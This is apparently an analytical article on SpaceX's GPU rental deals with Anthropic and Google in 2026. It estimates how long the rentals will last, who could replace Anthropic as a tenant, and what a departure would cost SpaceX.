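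SpaceX seems to be making another attempt at a leading model, prioritizing coding and using the rentals as a source of income. Its spending and staffing are stronger evidence of this than Musk's promises. Compute is the weakest part of the case, because nobody outside the company knows whether SpaceX is keeping enough for its own models.

### Google sells compute to rivals too

Google shows that a company can supply its competitors without giving up on its own models. Google and Broadcom have agreed to provide Anthropic with computing power, while Google also develops Gemini, which competes with Claude. It looked well behind OpenAI in 2023 and caught up over the next two years while running a large cloud business.

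But Google had advantages that SpaceX lacks. It designs its own AI chips, so it depends less on Nvidia, and its search advertising profits can pay for years of research. Google was also renting out computers long before it had a chatbot. It owns part of Anthropic, so it gains when Claude does well, whereas the published terms of SpaceX's deal give SpaceX only rent. Amazon and Microsoft are less encouraging examples, because both have huge cloud businesses and rent compute to leading AI developers, but neither has built a leading model.

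Google is perhaps the most useful comparison. In June 2026 it was selling capacity to Anthropic, but it also rented 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX because demand for Gemini was growing faster than its own data centres could handle. Musk was trying to do much the same for Grok in December, but by then SpaceX was competing for chips while rents were rising.

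## How long are the rentals likely to last?

Both of SpaceX's big rentals should last into the spring of 2027, when the notice periods first allow anyone to leave, and probably for some time after that. Anthropic seems unlikely to keep renting at the present scale until 2029, because it has ordered cheaper capacity from other suppliers. But if its business keeps growing as fast as it did in 2026, that capacity won't be enough, and Anthropic will still need SpaceX in the second half of 2027.

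### Anthropic's reasons to leave

The main reason is price. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about half of it ($5.0 billion) on short-term compute, almost certainly from SpaceX. According to Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts.

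The prospectus doesn't give the size of the premium. If it was 50%, SpaceX supplied about 41% of Anthropic's compute for half of Anthropic's compute spending. At that premium, buying the same compute at the long-term price would have saved Anthropic about $1.7 billion, turning its $567 million operating loss for the quarter into a profit of about $1.1 billion. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who will presumably notice the premium's effect on profit.

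Anthropic says it plans to "backfill" short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centres come online. It reserves the buildings early and orders the chips later, once it knows how many it needs. Cape Fear Advisors infers that Anthropic would drop SpaceX first, which seems right, since no other supplier it names costs as much per month or lets it leave on 90 days' notice.

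Anthropic executives reportedly told analysts at a recent meeting that the SpaceX agreements wouldn't continue beyond the middle of 2027, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议据悉难以长久* (2026), a Chinese report of 12 November. The report is secondhand and doesn't name the executives, but it fits the plan in the prospectus, and the middle of 2027 is the earliest Anthropic could be free of both agreements.

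Anthropic also has reason to worry about depending on a competitor. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's chips would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, for duplicate capacity, software changes and slower answers for users. The rent was then $1.25 billion a month. If the cost of moving has grown in line with the rent, it is now between $7 billion and $12 billion. A planned departure would be cheaper, because Anthropic could move its users gradually.

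Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July not to sabotage Anthropic. Even without sabotage, SpaceX could do a lot of damage by ending the rental with ordinary notice if Anthropic had nowhere else to go. Leaving SpaceX would only partly reduce Anthropic's dependence on competitors, because Google, another of its main suppliers, also sells a competing model.

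### Can its other suppliers replace SpaceX in time?

Anthropic has ordered a lot of compute from other suppliers. In late September, documents seen by Reuters showed that it planned to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over ten years, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the suppliers, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026). By November, its commitments of every kind came to about $895 billion. The most it could pay SpaceX is $120.5 billion, equal to about 13% of that total.

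But most of the money is due years from now. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic expects to pay about $45.8 billion for longer-term compute in the year to September 2027, including leases that haven't started yet. A full year of rent to SpaceX at the December rate would be $37 billion. So SpaceX's share of Anthropic's supply over the next year is much larger than 13%.

Whether $45.8 billion is enough depends on how fast Anthropic grows. Cape Fear Advisors works out two paths for Anthropic's revenue over the same 12 months. On one, growth continues the slowdown that began in the third quarter, when Anthropic added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, down from $6.8 billion in the second. On the other, revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter. Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and 58 cents in the third, which gives a rough range for what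 it would need to spend on compute.

| October 2026 to September 2027 | Growth slows | Growth stays at 47% a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $82 billion | $194 billion |
| Compute needed, at 48 to 58 cents per dollar | $39 billion to $47 billion | $93 billion to $112 billion |
| Longer-term compute on order | $46 billion | $46 billion |
| Shortfall | none to $2 billion | $47 billion to $67 billion |

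If growth slows that much, Anthropic will hardly need SpaceX and will probably give notice as soon as it can. If growth doesn't slow, even SpaceX's full capacity won't be enough. The break-even point is between $79 billion and $95 billion of revenue for the year, or about $20 billion to $24 billion a quarter. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, so one more quarter of growth like the last would take it past the break-even point.

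The calculation is crude because payments don't always fall in the same year as the compute they buy, new capacity will arrive faster towards the end of the period, and Anthropic may learn to serve its users with fewer chips. Still, growth would have to slow a lot for Anthropic to manage comfortably without SpaceX by the summer.

Some of the other capacity may also arrive late. About $214 billion of Anthropic's commitments carry termination rights or depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing or a site. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's deal with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on a building. Only $4.3 billion of the $214 billion is due before October 2027, so these deals matter more to how long Anthropic keeps renting from SpaceX after that than to whether it leaves in the spring.

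Musk thinks many such suppliers will fail. In October he wrote that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that depend entirely on AI data centres, and predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among the neoclouds. He benefits if customers believe this, since SpaceX has Starlink's income to fall back on. But Anthropic's prospectus also warns, more mildly, that capacity may be late, smaller or more expensive if suppliers lose their financing.

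### Musk's account of what Anthropic wants

Musk responded within hours to the report that Anthropic might not renew its rental in mid-2027. He wrote on X that SpaceX would gladly take the compute back but that he expected the opposite, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). On 18 November he said that Anthropic wanted "significantly more" capacity. Within days he said Anthropic could seek another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026).

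Musk is describing a customer's plans here, while building far more computing capacity than he has customers for. Anthropic doesn't seem to have said anything similar in public, and the plan in its prospectus suggests the opposite. An analysis by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, also contradicts him, according to *Musk* (Schock, 2026), a German summary of a Wccftech article. SemiAnalysis is otherwise very optimistic about SpaceX, which makes its doubts on this point more credible.

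Anthropic's actions so far support Musk better than its statements do. According to documents Reuters saw in late September, Anthropic could pay SpaceX up to $84.5 billion, nearly twice the May total, and within a month that maximum had risen again. A company eager to leave wouldn't normally enlarge its contract that often, though it might if it were desperate for chips over the winter.

The 10 gigawatts are harder to believe. Anthropic probably rents about 1 gigawatt from SpaceX now. At the price it agreed to in May, another 10 would cost $330 billion a year, while its annualized revenue in the third quarter was $68 billion. Anthropic could afford that only if its revenue grew several times larger or SpaceX charged much less.

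Both companies may be telling the truth. Anthropic could want more of SpaceX's newest chips and still intend to give up the older ones at Colossus. It could also want more compute this winter and less in a year. In May it expressed interest in helping to develop several gigawatts of compute in orbit, according to Axios, but that doesn't oblige it to rent anything. Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder, expects less than 1% of new compute to be in space in 2030, so orbital compute is unlikely to affect the current agreements.

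On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave security and alignment as the reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and no published account seems to link the delay to demand for compute. The delay probably makes little difference to SpaceX in any case, because Anthropic took SpaceX's GPUs mainly for inference, and it doesn't reduce the number of people using Claude. According to 龙, in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, Patel says Google's own chips, TPUs, do nearly all of Anthropic's pretraining.

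### Why does Google rent at all?

It is odd for Google to rent compute, because it has its own chips and one of the largest groups of data centres in the world. The simplest explanation is that it was short of capacity for Gemini, as it said when it signed.

The type of chip may be another reason. Patel says that TPUs handle all the inference for Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, but run some popular open models badly because their developers designed them for Nvidia's GPUs. Google Cloud's customers may want to run such models, which Google could serve on rented GPUs. This is a guess, since Google hasn't said which work it runs at SpaceX.

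Google's contract is small relative to its own capacity. The roughly 110,000 GPUs would draw about 0.2 gigawatts. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) compares the 13 gigawatts that SpaceX plans for 2027 with all the data-centre capacity Google has built since 1999. On that comparison, the rented GPUs equal less than 2% of Google's existing capacity, so Google could replace SpaceX more easily than Anthropic could. Google also has more to gain per chip by leaving, because it pays more than twice the hourly price in Anthropic's May agreement.

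*SpaceX Tesla AI Buildout Looking Super Risky* (Beyond The Hype, 2026), a pseudonymous investor's blog post of 20 October, predicted that Google would pull out within weeks or months and that Anthropic would follow in 2027. Google was never likely to leave that soon, because it can't give ordinary notice until the end of December. Five weeks after the post, Musk said Google wanted to rent more. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports his remark alongside the clause that lets Google leave in 2027. The two are compatible, because a customer that can leave easily takes little risk by renting extra chips during a shortage.

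Google will have less reason to keep renting as its own construction catches up, but it has also promised Anthropic a lot of capacity from 2027, and it can't use the TPUs it delivers under that deal for Gemini. It therefore seems more likely to rent through most of 2027 than either to leave in April or to stay until the contract ends in June 2029, though there is little evidence for any particular date.

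### Would SpaceX take the chips back?

In May Musk said SpaceX might need the compute back if supply became "super tight". He also promised not to leave Anthropic stranded and to give it a "reasonable off-ramp" (Jain, 2026, *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*). He didn't say whether the off-ramp would be longer than the 90 days in the contract.

Compute supply was arguably very tight by 5 December, when Musk was looking for outside capacity to run Grok. From the spring he will be able to reclaim the chips Anthropic rents instead. But SpaceX would lose money by doing so as long as it can rent a suitable GPU elsewhere for less than Anthropic pays for one.

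Taking back all the chips Anthropic rents would cost SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, and Grok couldn't replace that income soon. Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research estimated in May that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year, according to Fortune (2026). Grok has grown since, but Anthropic's rent is about $37 billion a year. Taking the chips back would also frighten companies that use SpaceX's GPUs or are considering them, because they would have seen SpaceX cut off its largest customer to help its own chatbot.

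A better reason for SpaceX to give notice would be to charge more. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya has suggested that if compute stays this scarce, SpaceX could end the Anthropic deal and rent the chips to others at two or three times the price. Based on the May price, that would be about $10.60 to $15.90 per GPU per hour. Google's price of $11.50 is within that range, which gives the idea some support, but Google probably got newer chips. It's also unclear how much Anthropic now pays per GPU. If the October amendments already raised the price, SpaceX has less to gain.

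Musk said he agreed to the deal partly because Anthropic's efforts to make Claude good for humanity had impressed him. But the terms the two companies summarised for investors don't seem to include any condition about Anthropic's conduct, though the full agreements could. Such a condition would hardly matter after the noncancelable periods end, because SpaceX could then leave without giving a reason. If Musk ended the deal over something Anthropic did, SpaceX would lose the same $3.1 billion a month, and other customers would wonder what he might object to in their own models.

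The exit clause is more likely to change the rent than to end the rentals. If market rents move far from what Anthropic pays, the two companies would usually do better to renegotiate the price than to bear the cost of moving. Sridhar Tayur of Carnegie Mellon did warn Quiroz-Gutierrez in July that SpaceX's customers could leave if cheaper capacity appeared.

### Who could replace Anthropic?

In October Musk said SpaceX could rent out its capacity several times over, and the company's lawyers had told regulators much the same in June. Interest is high, but few companies could rent a gigawatt at the price Anthropic pays.

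| Possible tenant | What is known | Could it replace Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Talks in July about capacity for running AI models, potentially worth billions of dollars | Probably only a small part |
| Microsoft | Talks over the summer | Yes, but probably at a lower price |
| Reflection AI | Already pays $150 million a month | Only if it grew about twentyfold |
| Google | Interested in renting more, according to Musk | Possibly |
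| SpaceX itself | Needs chips to train and run Grok | Yes, but without the rent |

Microsoft is the most promising prospective customer. According to 卜's *微软缺算力，马斯克补上？*, SemiAnalysis thought in August that Microsoft might sign a 3-gigawatt contract worth about $150 billion. Neither Microsoft nor SpaceX seems to have announced a contract since The Information reported their talks.

Even SemiAnalysis's optimistic figure implies that Microsoft would pay a much lower price than Anthropic. The figure works out at $50 billion per gigawatt over the whole contract, while Anthropic agreed in May to pay about $33 billion per gigawatt every year. Microsoft would therefore pay less per year if its contract lasted longer than 18 months, as a contract of that size surely would. Over five years, it would pay $10 billion per gigawatt each year, less than a third of Anthropic's price. SpaceX might accept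 the lower price in return for a customer that couldn't leave after a few months.

OpenAI could probably afford the chips too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, argues that these two companies can outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip. If he is right, the natural replacement for Anthropic is OpenAI, which Musk has taken to court, though he made peace with Anthropic when there was money to be made.

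The older chips would also be harder to rent. Roughly 200,000 of the chips at Colossus are Hoppers, and Dylan Patel says Blackwells can be about 30 times as fast when set up well. Customers would take older chips in a severe shortage, but would give them up first.

### How much new supply is coming?

Any replacement customer would have a growing supply of compute to choose from. By August 2026, Microsoft had signed contracts for more than 10 gigawatts of data centres that year. In July, Meta was negotiating to rent spare compute to Anthropic in a deal worth up to $10 billion over two years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The monthly payments would be about an eighth of what Anthropic will pay SpaceX, but the talks show that SpaceX isn't the only AI developer with chips to spare. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas power that US developers plan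 to build for their own data centres. Developers will certainly cancel many of those plans, and customers can't use a gas plant until someone adds a building and chips.

The biggest new competition for SpaceX's old chips may come from its own new ones. Knuhtsen and colleagues found 3.6 gigawatts under construction at its sites in early November and had identified locations for more than 9. 钛媒体's *Anthropic要跑？* cites an estimate by the investment bank Nomura that SpaceX will receive 20% to 40% of the NVL72 computers that Nvidia ships next year. The article argues that Musk is buying far more compute than he can use himself, so he needs large tenants more than ever. If Anthropic leaves in mid-2027, SpaceX will have to find a customer for its used chips while also trying to rent out several gigawatts of new ones.

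Dylan Patel expects the shortage to continue regardless. He argues that demand always grows faster than the supply of chips because each new generation of models can do so many more useful tasks. The economics support him for now. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic can earn more than $100 billion a year from each gigawatt of recent Nvidia chips used for inference. At that rate, even SpaceX's price of $33 billion leaves plenty of room for profit. But Anthropic earns that much only if customers buy everything the chips can produce, and they may not if several companies add gigawatts of computing capacity at once.

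### What a departure would cost SpaceX

The effect on SpaceX's revenue depends on how quickly it finds a new tenant and at what price. If Anthropic gives notice as early as possible and has left completely by the end of June 2027, the third quarter would be the first without its rent.

In the better case, SpaceX immediately rents out all of the chips for the same $3.1 billion a month, and its revenue doesn't change. But if the changeover took two weeks, SpaceX would lose about $1.4 billion.

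In the worse case, the chips go unrented for three months, and SpaceX then rents them out for 40% less. That is roughly the drop from the $5.30 per GPU-hour that Anthropic agreed to pay in May to the $3 that SemiAnalysis uses as a conservative rent. The table also shows the same case for Google's chips. The percentages assume that SpaceX would otherwise earn $35 billion a quarter, the middle of its forecast for the first quarter of 2027.

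| Worse case | Revenue lost in the first quarter | Revenue lost in each later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leaves | $9.3 billion (27%) | $3.7 billion (11%) |
| Google leaves | $2.8 billion (8%) | $1.1 billion (3%) |
| Both leave together | $12.1 billion (34%) | $4.8 billion (14%) |

If only Anthropic left, SpaceX would lose about $20 billion of revenue over the first year. That would be a larger share of its revenue if the rest of the company grew more slowly than SpaceX expects. If its other revenue stayed at the level of the third quarter of 2026, losing Anthropic's rent would cut quarterly revenue almost in half.

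Profit would suffer even more. SpaceX would save some electricity while the chips were idle, but depreciation and most other costs would continue. Nearly all of the lost revenue would therefore come out of operating income, which was only $431 million for the whole Super Intelligence segment in the third quarter. Even after SpaceX had found a new tenant, losing $3.7 billion in revenue a quarter would leave the segment with a large operating loss unless its other products were doing much better by then.

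Anthropic's two agreements can end about two months apart, which would help SpaceX a little by giving it time to find another customer for some of the chips before the rest became available.

Which case is more realistic depends largely on who ends the deal. If SpaceX does, the result would probably resemble the better case, because SpaceX would give notice only if it had a better use for the chips. Anthropic would leave because it had found enough cheaper compute elsewhere, and by then SpaceX's other potential customers might well have found some too.
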